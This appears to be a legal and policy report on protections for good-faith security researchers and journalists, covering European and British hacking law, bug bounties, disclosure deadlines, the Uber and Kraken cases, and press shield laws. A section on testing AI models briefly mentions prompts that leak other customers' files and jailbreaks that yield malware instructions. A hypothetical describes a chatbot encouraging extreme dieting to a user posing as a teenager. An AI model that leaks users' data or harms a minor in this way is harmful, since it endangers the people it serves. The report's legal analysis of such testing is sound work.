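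Threat intelligence, which can involve entering criminals' servers to see what they are planning, appears to be outside the plan as well. When an MP asked Jarvis whether the defence would include it, the written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), contained no commitment. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry about having entered a criminal's network, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. British researchers therefore already depend on a prosecutor's judgement, without the written policy that Americans have.

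The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. In July 2026, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the bill as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the government has introduced it since. The bill is easily confused with UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), which covers organisations involved in threats from foreign powers and has already become law.

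The reform may be some way off, since a senior National Crime Agency official expects another part of the same package, Cybercrime Risk Orders, in late 2027 or early 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). These orders would let the authorities restrict what a suspected hacker may do even before they have enough evidence to prosecute. They could matter to honest testers because an order could come long before a trial, when the defence would help. It is unclear whether someone who could plead the defence would be safe from an order.

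### What a court could check

Suppose an amateur in Ghent books an appointment on a clinic's website on a Saturday evening. The amateur changes one digit of the number at the end of the page's address and sees another patient's booking.

In Belgium the amateur has probably done enough to show the flaw, and should stop. If they found it at eight o'clock, the short notice must reach the clinic and the Centre by eight on Sunday evening, and the full report by eight on Tuesday. They should keep a log of what they did. EU data protection law also requires them to store the stranger's booking securely and delete it when the procedure ends. A careful amateur can do all this without a lawyer, though it is a lot to ask. In Portugal the same person would need to report at once, with no fixed deadline in hours.

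Under the British plan, a person in the same position would have no defence, however careful they were. An accredited professional might not have one either, because changing the web address to open someone's record goes further than scanning.

Records can show whether a tester met many of the Belgian conditions. Emails show when the tester reported the flaw and whether they asked for money. The clinic's server records show how many bookings they opened and whether they tried to guess passwords. These records can also expose a lie, such as when someone downloads patient files for a week and then claims to have found the flaw that day. The Centre advises testers to report before the owner starts closing off access or the police open an investigation, since a later report looks like an attempt to escape blame.

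Other conditions are harder to verify. Nobody can easily prove that they deleted the last copy of a file. Proportionality depends on a judgement about what was necessary, although the logs show what happened. When the 24-hour period starts also depends on what the tester should reasonably have known. Both laws also set conditions on motive. Someone who opened one record, reported it on time and secretly sold the method to a criminal would pass every check on the logs, and would fail on intent only if an investigator found the sale.

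The Centre reviews whether a tester met the conditions, with help from prosecutors where needed, but only the courts can decide. The Centre cites no judgment that has applied the conditions. Portugal's conditions took effect only in April 2026, so its courts have had little time to apply them.

Accreditation is much easier to check. A police officer can look up a name on a register in a minute, and a chartered professional has a title to lose. But a register shows little about what a person will do next. Poireault reports that the first person convicted under the most serious section of the Computer Misuse Act worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The rule also excludes more than 99 per cent of the profession if 300 people qualify, not counting students and hobbyists.

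The accrediting body, the UK Cyber Security Council, could also become accountable to a minister. Baroness Northover tabled an amendment to a separate bill, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), that would make this change and give the council a statutory role in accrediting security staff at regulated organisations. If the amendment passed and the government kept its accreditation rule, a body answerable to a minister would help decide who could legally look for flaws, including flaws in the government's own systems.

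### Testing how an AI model behaves

These three approaches offer little help to people who test chatbots, because they deal with hacking offences and someone who types prompts into an ordinary account usually has not broken into anything. The Belgian and Portuguese conditions also do not stop a company from closing the account. Britain has a separate defence for authorised people who test image generators for illegal imagery, but the planned change to the Computer Misuse Act would cover only scanning.

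Belgium's law comes closest to covering AI. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A prompt that makes a company's assistant reveal another customer's files easily meets this definition, and a jailbreak that produces instructions for malware might. A model's tendency to give worse advice to people with foreign names almost certainly does not, because no attacker is exploiting it. The law protects testers of systems in Belgium, so a tester in Brussels who probes a model running on American servers may have to rely on American law.

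The Belgian deadlines would also suit this work badly. A broken website usually fails the same way each time, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt in twenty. A tester may need hundreds of attempts to learn whether it is a real weakness, so it is hard to say at which attempt the 24 hours would begin. If the same prompt worked on five companies' models, the tester would have to notify all five. The ban on publishing the method could be a bigger problem, because other researchers need the exact prompts to check the result.

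Security firms increasingly look for flaws with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which raises the question of who is doing the testing. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need these tools because attackers already use AI to find flaws faster than human teams can deal with them. Lord Fuller worried about criminals using the same automation. Belgium's limits on conduct could apply to a person who sends out an agent, although that person would have to make sure it stopped after one record. The British plan requires the accredited researcher to run the test personally, and the people briefed on it said it did not address whether an agent's work would count.

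## Bug bounties and disclosure deadlines

Belgium's conditions on reporting, pay and publication resemble rules that technology companies already used. A company can publish a vulnerability disclosure programme, which tells outsiders what they may test and where to report flaws. A programme that also pays for findings is a bug bounty. In both, the company's own staff decide who acted in good faith, usually in private.

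### From scope to publication

A bug bounty programme begins with its scope, a list of the websites, apps or devices that outsiders may test, and then sets the terms of permission. *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan* (Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds, 2023), a court filing for Uber's former security chief, describes a bargain in which researchers may look for flaws but must report them to the company instead of using them. In return, the company pays the researchers and agrees not to sue them or call the police. Uber's programme invited "anybody on the internet", so researchers did not need any particular status to take part.

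The tester then sends a report with enough detail for engineers to reproduce the flaw. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, for example, requires testers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, return anything they took and explain how the flaw works, according to CoinDesk's *Kraken Says Hackers Turned to 'Extortion' After Exploiting Bug for $3M* (2024).

Staff then triage the reports, deciding which are real and how serious they are. Most reports do not lead to a payment. In its first 100 days, Uber's programme received more than 2,000 reports and paid $345,000 for more than 160 flaws, so about one report in twelve earned money, and the average payment was about $2,100. Some of the unpaid reports are honest mistakes, but Kraken also receives fake reports every day from people claiming to be researchers, according to its security chief, Percoco (2024).

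The company then fixes the flaw and pays the finder, usually according to how much damage the flaw could have done. DL News reported that Kraken pays up to $1.5 million for the most serious flaws. The finder can publish once users have had time to install the fix, though many companies reserve the right to refuse publication.

The order of these steps matters as much as the steps themselves. A tester who gets permission, looks for a flaw, reports it and is then told about payment is easy to tell from someone who takes data, names a price and gets permission afterwards. Emails and server logs usually show the order of events.

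### Why finders set deadlines

Coordinated disclosure only works if the vendor fixes the flaw. Fixing it costs money, and customers rarely complain about a flaw they have never heard of. A disclosure deadline stops the vendor from keeping the flaw secret for as long as it likes, which it could do if the finder promised to stay silent until the fix was ready.

Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014, sets the best-known disclosure deadline. When the team began, vendors could take six months to fix a flaw, according to SoftwareReviews. By 2020 they were fixing 97.7 per cent of the team's findings within 90 days. The team partly credited its disclosure policy, Security Magazine reported. An amateur's deadline probably carries less weight than Google's.

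The current rule, set out in Google Project Zero (2019), gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor does so, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them when the 90 days run out. For example, if the team reports a flaw in a phone chip on 1 March, the deadline is 30 May. A fix on 20 April means publication on 20 May, while a fix on 29 May delays publication until 28 June. If there is no fix, the team publishes the details on 30 May and users have to protect themselves.

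The team added the 30 days in 2021 to give users time to install a fix, which The Record noted can take large organisations weeks. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it publicly names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explained that a chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers pass it on, and that a flaw is only fixed for users once they install the update. Phone makers learn from the early notice to expect a fix, but attackers also learn which product to look at, although the notice contains no technical details. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

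A disclosure deadline can be good evidence that the person who found a flaw isn't an extortionist. A finder who sets the date on the day of the report, on the same terms for every vendor, has given up the power to bargain over it. An extortionist needs that power because the threat works only if the victim can avert it by paying. So it helps to ask what would change the publication date. For Project Zero, only a fix does. If money would also change it, the finder is using the deadline for extortion.

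Meeting a disclosure deadline is only weak evidence about the rest of a finder's conduct. A finder could report a flaw to the vendor, sell it to a criminal the next day and publish on day 90 without breaking any promise in the policy. Meeting the deadline also doesn't show how the finder got in or how much data they copied. And someone who publishes early may be honest, for instance if attackers are already using the flaw and users need a warning.

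### The Uber payment

In 2016 two men who had stolen data from Uber received $100,000 through its bounty programme. Both later pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy, and a jury convicted the security chief who had arranged the payment.

On 14 November 2016 an anonymous emailer told Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, about a "major vulnerability". The sender and a partner had already downloaded files containing 57 million records of riders and drivers. They sent Uber a sample and demanded money to delete the rest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*. The emailer wanted a six-figure sum, and Sullivan's lawyers accept that this felt extortionate to some of his team. Uber's bug bounty programme nominally capped payments at $10,000, according to the criminal complaint described in MPR News'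 *Former Uber executive charged with paying 'hush money' to conceal massive breach* (2020).

Uber paid in two halves, on 8 and 14 December, before it knew who the men were. They signed a non-disclosure agreement, first under false names and then, after Uber traced them in January, under their real names. The agreement presented the theft as research under the bounty programme and falsely stated that they had taken no data.

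On 11 December, between the two payments from Uber, the same men sent LinkedIn a sample of data stolen from another service it owned. They wanted "a big payment" and mentioned that a large company had already paid them. Uber had wrongly accepted them as acting in good faith, and within days they were using that to support their next demand. LinkedIn kept them talking in the hope of identifying them for the police, and paid nothing.

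The two men, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in October 2019, and Sullivan went on trial in 2022. When the email arrived, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection, was investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Sullivan had testified to the agency ten days earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* describes how Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and kept the breach from the lawyers dealing with the FTC. The jury found him guilty of obstructing the investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

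The defence had substance. According to Cariello and colleagues, Sullivan's team protected the data, identified the men and made sure that nobody published any of it. Uber's then chief executive approved the payment, 31 employees knew about the incident, and witnesses on both sides testified that Sullivan had acted in good faith. Even the new chief executive who fired Sullivan thought it right to pay to keep customers' data safe, and objected only to the secrecy. The lawyers' main legal argument was that a computer's owner decides who may use it, so if Uber accepted the men into its programme afterwards, Sullivan could reasonably believe that their access was no longer a crime.

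The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in March 2025 and confirmed its decision in an amended opinion that November. In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) held that a person must have permission at the moment of access, so an agreement signed weeks later could not "launder" the crime. McKeown added that an agreement meant to legalise the access would have described it accurately. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

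The ruling is mostly good news for honest testers. McKeown reasoned that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively, making research a crime even though it was authorised at the time. Extortionists could also demand retroactive admission to the bounty programme as part of the ransom. But the court expressly left open whether joining a bounty programme gives a researcher legal authorisation.

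The Security Innovation Network, an industry group that supported Sullivan, warned that the ruling might make companies and ethical hackers less willing to disclose flaws (Dinzeo, 2025, *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*). That is most plausible for someone who stumbles on a flaw outside any programme and reports it at once. The company can still decline to sue, but it can no longer promise that the person's access was lawful. That person would have to rely on the Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith researchers, which does not cover extortion.

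The evidence against the two men was clear. They had no permission, took far more data than they needed to prove the flaw, and demanded money to delete it. Uber knew all this within days but still called them researchers, because the label helped hide the breach from a regulator. A company that tests for good faith itself may have its own reasons to pass someone who should fail, and nobody outside Uber was in a position to check.

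### Kraken and CertiK

The dispute between Kraken and CertiK, a crypto security firm, is harder to judge because CertiK was an established company and the flaw was real. In June 2024 its researchers found a way to credit a Kraken account with money nobody had deposited. They tested it for five days, withdrew nearly $3 million and reported the flaw. Kraken's staff contained it in 47 minutes. The money came from Kraken's own funds, so no customer lost anything.

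In a public thread on 19 June, Percoco accused an unnamed research company of extortion and said that Kraken was treating the matter as a criminal case. CertiK then identified itself as the company, and the news site Coinlive relayed CertiK's answers to the main accusations.

| Point in dispute | Kraken's account | CertiK's account |
|---|---|---|
| The amount | A first credit of $4 was enough to prove the flaw and earn a large bounty | It was looking for the point at which Kraken's alarms would go off, and never reached it |
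| The report | The first report left out the large withdrawals, and CertiK refused to give a full account of what it had done | It sent a detailed report and enough account addresses for Kraken to find every transaction |
| Returning the money | CertiK refused until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have caused | It always promised to return the money |
| Payment | CertiK demanded that Kraken hold a call with CertiK's own sales staff | It never asked for a bounty, and Kraken raised the subject first |

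CertiK also complained that Kraken had threatened individual employees and demanded the wrong amount in an unreasonably short time, without providing addresses to send it to. It returned the amount shown in its own records, in a different mix of currencies than Kraken had requested. On 20 June Percoco confirmed that the funds were back, apart from a small amount lost to fees. The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug* reported allegations from others in the industry that CertiK's timeline did not match public transaction records, and that addresses linked to the withdrawals had used a US-sanctioned service for disguising where money comes from. CertiK did not answer the site's questions.

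Whether this was extortion depends on private calls and emails, which each side has described in its own favour. The return of the money does not settle the question, because either a thief facing a public accusation or a researcher who had been waiting for an address to send it to might have given it back.

The amount and the five days, which CertiK doesn't dispute, show that it went too far whatever its motive. Its question about the alarms was reasonable, because an exchange that fails to notice $3 million leaving has a second serious flaw. But CertiK could have reported the first flaw on the first day and asked Kraken's permission to test the alarms. Its statement that it was not taking part in the bounty programme fits the claim that it was not after a reward, but the programme was also the only source of permission to test Kraken. In a later, undated statement, CertiK admitted "errors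 in judgment" and poor communication, but not extortion, and said that it had changed its procedures with the help of outside lawyers.

### Early warnings that may reach attackers

During coordinated disclosure, a few people know about a flaw while most users are still exposed to it. The finder has to trust everyone the vendor tells, and the law sometimes determines whom the vendor must tell.

China adopted rules on security flaws in July 2021 that took effect that September and require vendors to pass flaw reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* still describes a two-day duty, which it applies to network operators. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* shows that the rules only encourage outside finders to report to the vendor. But when a finder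 does so, the vendor must then tell the ministry, probably long before there is a fix, because few vendors can repair a serious flaw in two days.

The law requires reporting. Chinese state hackers are suspected of using the reports before the flaws are fixed. The rules make this possible, but their text does not show that it happens.

Microsoft has restricted its Active Protections Program partly because of laws like this. The programme gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare defences for their customers. In July 2025 hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The victims included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, according to ProPublica.

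The dates made people suspect a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the original flaw at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the attacks began as early as 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had passed the information on. It had already blamed a Chinese company in 2012 for leaking details of a Windows flaw, according to TecnetOne.

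The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. Attackers could have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone at the contest. ProPublica also discovered that a Microsoft engineering team based in China had maintained SharePoint for years, which is another possible route. No public evidence links that team to the attacks or identifies a partner as the source.

Microsoft did not wait for that proof before limiting early access for partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson said, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. These partners no longer get sample code that demonstrates a flaw. They receive a general written description, and only when the fix comes out, Windows Central reported.

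Partners had already signed contracts that forbid taking part in attacks, and Microsoft said it removed those it caught breaking them. The new restriction depends on where a company is based, regardless of its conduct or intentions. One argument for this is that even a company that wants to keep a secret may be legally required to share it. But the restriction also hurts honest Chinese security firms and their customers, who now get protection later than everyone else.

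### The University of Minnesota's test on Linux

In 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether someone could plant a flaw in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change to Linux, and maintainers review the proposals by email. The researchers sent in a few small changes under invented names. Each appeared to fix a minor problem, but some would also have introduced a flaw. The researchers said that when a maintainer seemed ready to accept a flawed change, they pointed out the problem and supplied a correct version, so no flaw reached users.

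The researchers would have passed most tests of good faith. They worked at a real university, studied a serious question, and had their paper accepted by a leading security conference. They took no data and asked for no money. The university's ethics board also cleared the study, deciding that it was not research on human beings, although the researchers had applied only after running it.

The maintainers disagreed, since the experiment had tested their judgement and taken their time without permission. The dispute became public in April 2021, when a student from the same group sent more poor changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were a second experiment, banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier work. The student replied that the changes came from a new tool for finding bugs. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper within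 days.

The researchers could have asked one or two senior Linux developers to approve and oversee the test without telling the reviewers. Companies that test their own staff with fake emails get approval from someone in charge in the same way. This would have answered the best argument for what the researchers did, which is that telling every reviewer in advance would have ruined the study. The researchers' own precautions dealt with the danger to Linux users but overlooked the reviewers.

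The ban was then the opposite mistake, because it applied to everyone at the university, including people who had never heard of the study. Linux developers reviewed 435 earlier contributions from Minnesota, and the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported in May 2021 that the great majority were sound. The maintainers had once trusted a university address as a sign of good faith, but after the experiment they could no longer tell whether a bad change from Minnesota was a test or an honest mistake.

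## Journalism shield laws and the responsible journalism test

In most democracies anyone may call themselves a journalist, so courts that protect journalists often have few credentials to check. American shield laws, which let journalists refuse to name confidential sources, mostly depend on a definition of who does journalism. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, looks more closely at how the journalist behaved.

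### What a shield law covers

In November 1969 Paul Branzburg, a reporter at the Louisville *Courier-Journal*, described watching two young people turn marijuana into hashish. He had promised not to name them, but a grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence to prosecute, wanted to know who they were.

Kentucky already had a shield law that protected the source of anything a reporter obtained and published. The state's highest court held that it did not apply because Branzburg had seen the crime in person. Reporters could withhold an informant's name under the law, but they still had to describe what they had witnessed.

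Branzburg also relied on the First Amendment, and lost 5–4 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). The majority held that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions like anyone else. It added that gathering news does not excuse other crimes, such as stealing documents or tapping a phone. Most states now have shield laws that soften the first part of the ruling but not the second, so a reporter who breaks into a computer has no more protection than any other intruder.

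Reporters may, however, publish material that someone else took illegally. In the 1990s a stranger recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. One of them talked about going to the other side's homes to "blow off their front porches", according to FIRE's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. A radio host later played the tape. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the broadcasters, holding that a stranger's crime does not remove protection from speech about a matter of public concern. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained that the media must have played no part in the illegal act but may know about it. Two of the six justices in the majority wanted a narrower rule. In their concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bartnicki v Vopper*, they stressed that the tape revealed a possible threat of physical harm.

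The rule therefore depends on whether the journalist received the material or took it. Emails and payment records can often show which happened, but some cases fall in between, such as when a reporter pays a source or asks for more material.

### Who counts as a journalist

Justice Byron White, who wrote the majority opinion in *Branzburg*, said one reason to refuse a constitutional privilege was that journalists are difficult to define. Courts would eventually have to decide which "categories of newsmen" qualified. White found that questionable because press freedom belongs to the "lonely pamphleteer" as well as to large publishers. The News Media & The Law (2005) traces the phrase "lonely pamphleteer" to the ruling.

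Legislatures that pass shield laws have to define who counts as a journalist. Kentucky's law, quoted in the Supreme Court's opinion, covered people employed by or otherwise connected with a newspaper or broadcaster. That criterion is mostly about status, which is easy to check, but it excludes a pamphleteer with no publisher. The alternative is to define journalism by function, so that the law covers anyone who regularly gathers news for the public.

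A California appeals court took the functional approach in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Two websites had published details of an unreleased Apple product, and Apple wanted to find out who had leaked them. Apple argued that the sites were not practicing legitimate journalism. The court declined to judge what was legitimate and held that the shield law covered the sites because they gathered and published news. It distinguished them from someone who posts casually in an open forum.

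New Jersey's highest court dealt with such a poster in *Too Much Media v. Hale* (2011). Shellee Hale had used a message board to accuse a software company of hiding a data breach and threatening people, and the company sued for defamation. Hale claimed to be investigating the industry for a planned news site. A lower court had looked for signs of professionalism, such as credentials, notes and fact-checking. The state supreme court dropped those requirements but still ruled against Hale, because the statute required a connection to news media and a message board was too unlike a newspaper or broadcaster. So an unknown amateur could qualify in New Jersey, but probably not by posting findings on a message board, as amateurs usually do.

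The PRESS Act, a proposed federal shield law, would have defined journalists broadly by their work, covering anyone who "regularly" gathers, writes or publishes news or information of public interest, even without a degree, an employer or pay. Even this definition would exclude someone who publishes a single important finding and then returns to another job. The government could still have forced disclosure to prevent terrorism or imminent violence, and could have investigated journalists suspected of a crime or of working for a foreign power or a terrorist group. The House of Representatives passed the bill without opposition in January 2024, but it failed in the Senate that December.

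### Federal protection since 2025

There is no federal shield law, so journalists in federal cases rely on Justice Department rules, a 1980 statute on searches, and how courts interpret the First Amendment. The department weakened its rules in May 2025. The 2022 version had generally barred prosecutors from using subpoenas or warrants to get records from journalists who were gathering news, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Changes Policy To Authorize Compulsory Process For Reporters’ Records* (2025). The 2022 rules did not count certain acts as newsgathering, including unlawful access to a computer.

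The Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) justified removing the old limits by saying that they had hindered subpoenas to journalists who coordinated with officials to leak protected material. Congress had never enacted those limits, as Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out, so a new administration could remove them.

Under the current rule, eCFR's *Policy regarding obtaining information*, prosecutors usually need the Attorney General's approval. They should also have tried other sources first, and the information should be essential to the case. The rule excludes agents of foreign powers and members of terrorist groups, even if they work for a news organisation. It doesn't define "members of the news media", so the department decides who counts. It also protects only "lawful" newsgathering but doesn't define "lawful". Like the department's policy on hacking charges,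 it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

Several cases tested these protections in 2026. On 14 January, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took two laptops, a phone and other devices. They were looking for messages from a government contractor they had already arrested over leaked secrets. Natanson had more than 1,200 confidential sources, nearly all irrelevant to the case.

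The warrant application did not mention the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally forbids searches for the working materials of anyone who appears to intend to publish them in a newspaper, book or broadcast. Someone with no employer could therefore qualify, but the law makes an exception for people whom investigators have good reason to suspect of the crime in question. Nobody claimed that Natanson was a suspect. In May Judge Anthony Trenga ruled that a judge, not the department's own staff, should go through the devices. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026), Trenga weighed whether the information was relevant, whether the government could get it another way, and whether the government had a compelling interest in it.

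The exception for suspects matters most to journalists whom prosecutors accuse of hacking. Tim Burke, a Florida journalist, faced federal hacking charges in 2024 over unaired Fox News footage. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law*, Burke has since sued over a secret search of months of his emails and messages, in which the government also left out press law.

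In July prosecutors withdrew subpoenas to three *New York Times* reporters who had written about the aircraft Qatar gave to President Trump. Judge Arun Subramanian told prosecutors that subpoenas to journalists should be "the last step" and would have rejected the demands had they not been withdrawn, according to *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). So the rule had some effect in court even though reporters cannot enforce it. *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* (Deese, 2026) reported that the judge also ordered prosecutors to hand over internal communications. In this case the government's good faith needed checking. *Branzburg* allows for such a check, since White wrote that official harassment meant to disrupt a reporter's relationship with sources would have no justification.

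On 10 November, a federal appeals court told a lower court to narrow an order that prosecutors had obtained for LinkedIn's records on a group of journalists. The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories over 18 months, and the order would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on LinkedIn. The judges refused to cancel the order because the government also had a duty to protect national security (ABC News, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*, 2026).

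The department's rules do not protect journalists when a private person wants a source's name. Catherine Herridge, formerly of Fox News, refused to identify the sources for a story about a scientist who later sued the government over the leak. A judge fined Herridge $800 a day for contempt. The fines have been on hold since August, and the Supreme Court could decide as soon as December whether to hear the case, according to *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026).

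### The European test

The European test comes from a case about the chairman of Peugeot. In 1989, during a pay dispute at the company, the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* published figures from his tax assessments, which showed that his income had risen by nearly half in two years. An unidentified tax official had apparently leaked the documents. French courts convicted two of the paper's staff, Roger Fressoz and Claude Roire, of handling photocopies of the assessments.

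In *Fressoz and Roire v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the convictions violated freedom of expression. The court held that journalists may reveal information of general interest if they act in good faith, have an accurate factual basis, and provide reliable and precise information in keeping with the ethics of journalism. Roire had checked that the documents were genuine. Local taxpayers could look up some information about the chairman's income, so the French state had less reason to punish the newspaper for revealing it. The ruling did not cover the official who leaked the papers, because the court has separate criteria for whistleblowers.

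The responsible journalism test includes good faith as a condition, as the American hacking policy does. But its other conditions give a court facts to check, such as whether an article matches the documents it relies on and whether the reporter asked the subject for a reply.

The condition about ethics is less precise. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), a journalist had published parts of an ambassador's confidential memo about compensation for Holocaust victims' assets. The court upheld a fine of 800 Swiss francs, partly because the articles had quoted the memo selectively and made the ambassador look worse than the full text did. Five of the 17 judges disagreed. Their concern is understandable, because a court that examines tone and selection can end up making editorial decisions for the newspaper.

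*Pentikäinen v. Finland* (2015) applied the test to a journalist's conduct at a demonstration in Helsinki. Markus Pentikäinen, a magazine photographer, stayed after the police had ordered everyone to leave. Officers held him for more than 17 hours, and a court convicted him of disobeying them but imposed no penalty. By 13 votes to four, the European court found no violation. It held that responsible journalism includes obeying the law while gathering news, so breaking the law counts heavily against a journalist but does not decide the case. It also noted that the police could not easily have recognised him as a journalist.

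Two other cases are closer to probing an AI model. In *Haldimann v. Switzerland* (2015), reporters had used a hidden camera to test an insurance broker's advice. They had disguised the broker's face and voice, and the court sided with them. In *Salihu v. Sweden* (2016), reporters had illegally bought a pistol to show how easy it was, then promptly given it to the police. The court rejected their complaint about being fined. Both teams were doing serious work, but the Swedish courts had reasoned that the pistol reporters could have made their point without completing the purchase.

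### The Missouri reporter and Project Veritas

In October 2021 Josh Renaud of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri state website for looking up teachers' qualifications was exposing their Social Security numbers. The page's source code, which any browser can display, contained the numbers in an easily decoded form, though they did not appear on the screen. Renaud confirmed the flaw with three teachers and a cybersecurity professor. The newspaper told the education department about the flaw and published its story only after the department had removed the pages.

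Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, called Renaud a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation. Emails released later showed that officials had drafted a statement thanking the newspaper, and that an FBI agent had not considered the incident a network intrusion. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, four months after the governor's accusation, but said there was an argument that someone had broken the law. Missouri's computer crime statute is broad enough to cover people who examine someone else's information without authorisation.

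A shield law would not have helped Renaud, because nobody was asking him to name a source. He would probably have passed the European test, since the story was accurate, he looked at few records and the newspaper gave the state time to act. He would also have met most of the conditions set for security researchers. Yet an official whose government the story had embarrassed called for prosecution, and Renaud had to wait for another official to decide whether to prosecute him.

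Project Veritas, an activist group known for hidden-camera stings, had a weaker case. In 2020 Aimee Harris found a diary that Ashley Biden, Joe Biden's daughter, had left at a friend's house in Florida. Harris and Robert Kurlander offered it to Project Veritas. They then went back to the house and took more of Ashley Biden's belongings, which prosecutors said would help the group confirm that the diary was real. The group paid them $40,000 but never published the diary. Harris and Kurlander pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to transport stolen property across state lines.

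The FBI searched the homes of Project Veritas's founder, James O'Keefe, and two former employees in November 2021. O'Keefe said the group had acted as any newsroom would with a tip. Prosecutors replied that its secret recordings were not journalism in any accepted sense. The American Civil Liberties Union disliked the group's methods but still worried about the precedent the searches could set.

A judge appointed an outside reviewer to go through the seized phones, much as a judge later took over the review in Natanson's case. In December 2023 the judge in the Project Veritas case rejected the group's First Amendment claim and let prosecutors have the relevant material. Prosecutors have not charged anyone at the group over the diary.

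The two sides argued at length over whether Project Veritas was journalism. A functional definition like the PRESS Act's might well have covered it, since it regularly gathered and published material about public affairs. But that question mattered less than what its staff did before the second trip to the house. *Bartnicki* would support their right to publish the diary if they only received it, but not if they asked the sellers to steal more. The same rule would apply to the *New York Times*.

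### Why democracies do not license journalists

A register of journalists would shorten many of these disputes. England once required printers to get approval before they published, but Parliament let that licensing system lapse in 1695. Most democracies have avoided press licensing since then. Italy is an exception and has had a professional register of journalists since 1963.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights explained the usual objection to licensing journalists in 1985, after Costa Rica convicted an American reporter, Stephen Schmidt, of working without belonging to the national journalists' association. The court advised that compulsory membership violated freedom of expression. A state can license doctors because practising medicine is not itself a basic right, but publishing information is. Licensing also creates a practical problem, because a government that runs the register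 could remove journalists who report on it.

A drawback of not licensing journalists is that impostors can claim the role too. North Korean hackers have posed as reporters to trick policy experts into opening their messages. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press journalist to get a teenager suspected of bomb threats to open a link with tracking software. Without an official register, a source has to call the newsroom to check that a reporter is real. Freelancers are harder to check than staff reporters, and sources who have been tricked once may stop talking to either.

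Many institutions compromise by accrediting journalists for something scarce, such as a seat in a parliamentary gallery. A journalist who loses the seat is inconvenienced but can still report legally.

### A reporter who tests a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a reporter in San Francisco hears from an employee of an AI company that its chatbot encourages extreme dieting. The reporter opens an account posing as a 14-year-old, records a week of conversations and publishes the worst of them. The company closes the account and sues its unnamed employee for leaking secrets.

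If the company went to a California court to get the employee's name from the reporter, the shield law should protect the reporter's refusal, as it did in the Apple case. It would probably also protect a blogger who regularly covers AI. Someone who posted the conversations once on a forum would have a much weaker claim.

Shield laws do little to protect a reporter's test conversations with an AI system. The reporter wrote the prompts, so there is no source to protect, and the company already has a copy. If federal investigators asked the company for the conversations, the Justice Department's rule might require the Attorney General's approval, because the rule covers business records that could reveal a journalist's techniques. But the company can search its own logs without anyone's approval. If the reporter pasted in part of an internal document, the logs might help the company find the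 employee who shared it.

The First Amendment also does not stop the company from closing the account, because it restricts only the government. It might not defeat a claim for breach of contract either. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that newspapers could be liable for breaking a promise of confidentiality to a source, because ordinary law on promises applies to the press. Terms of service are also promises, so journalists and campaign groups that collect data from social media platforms face the same problem.

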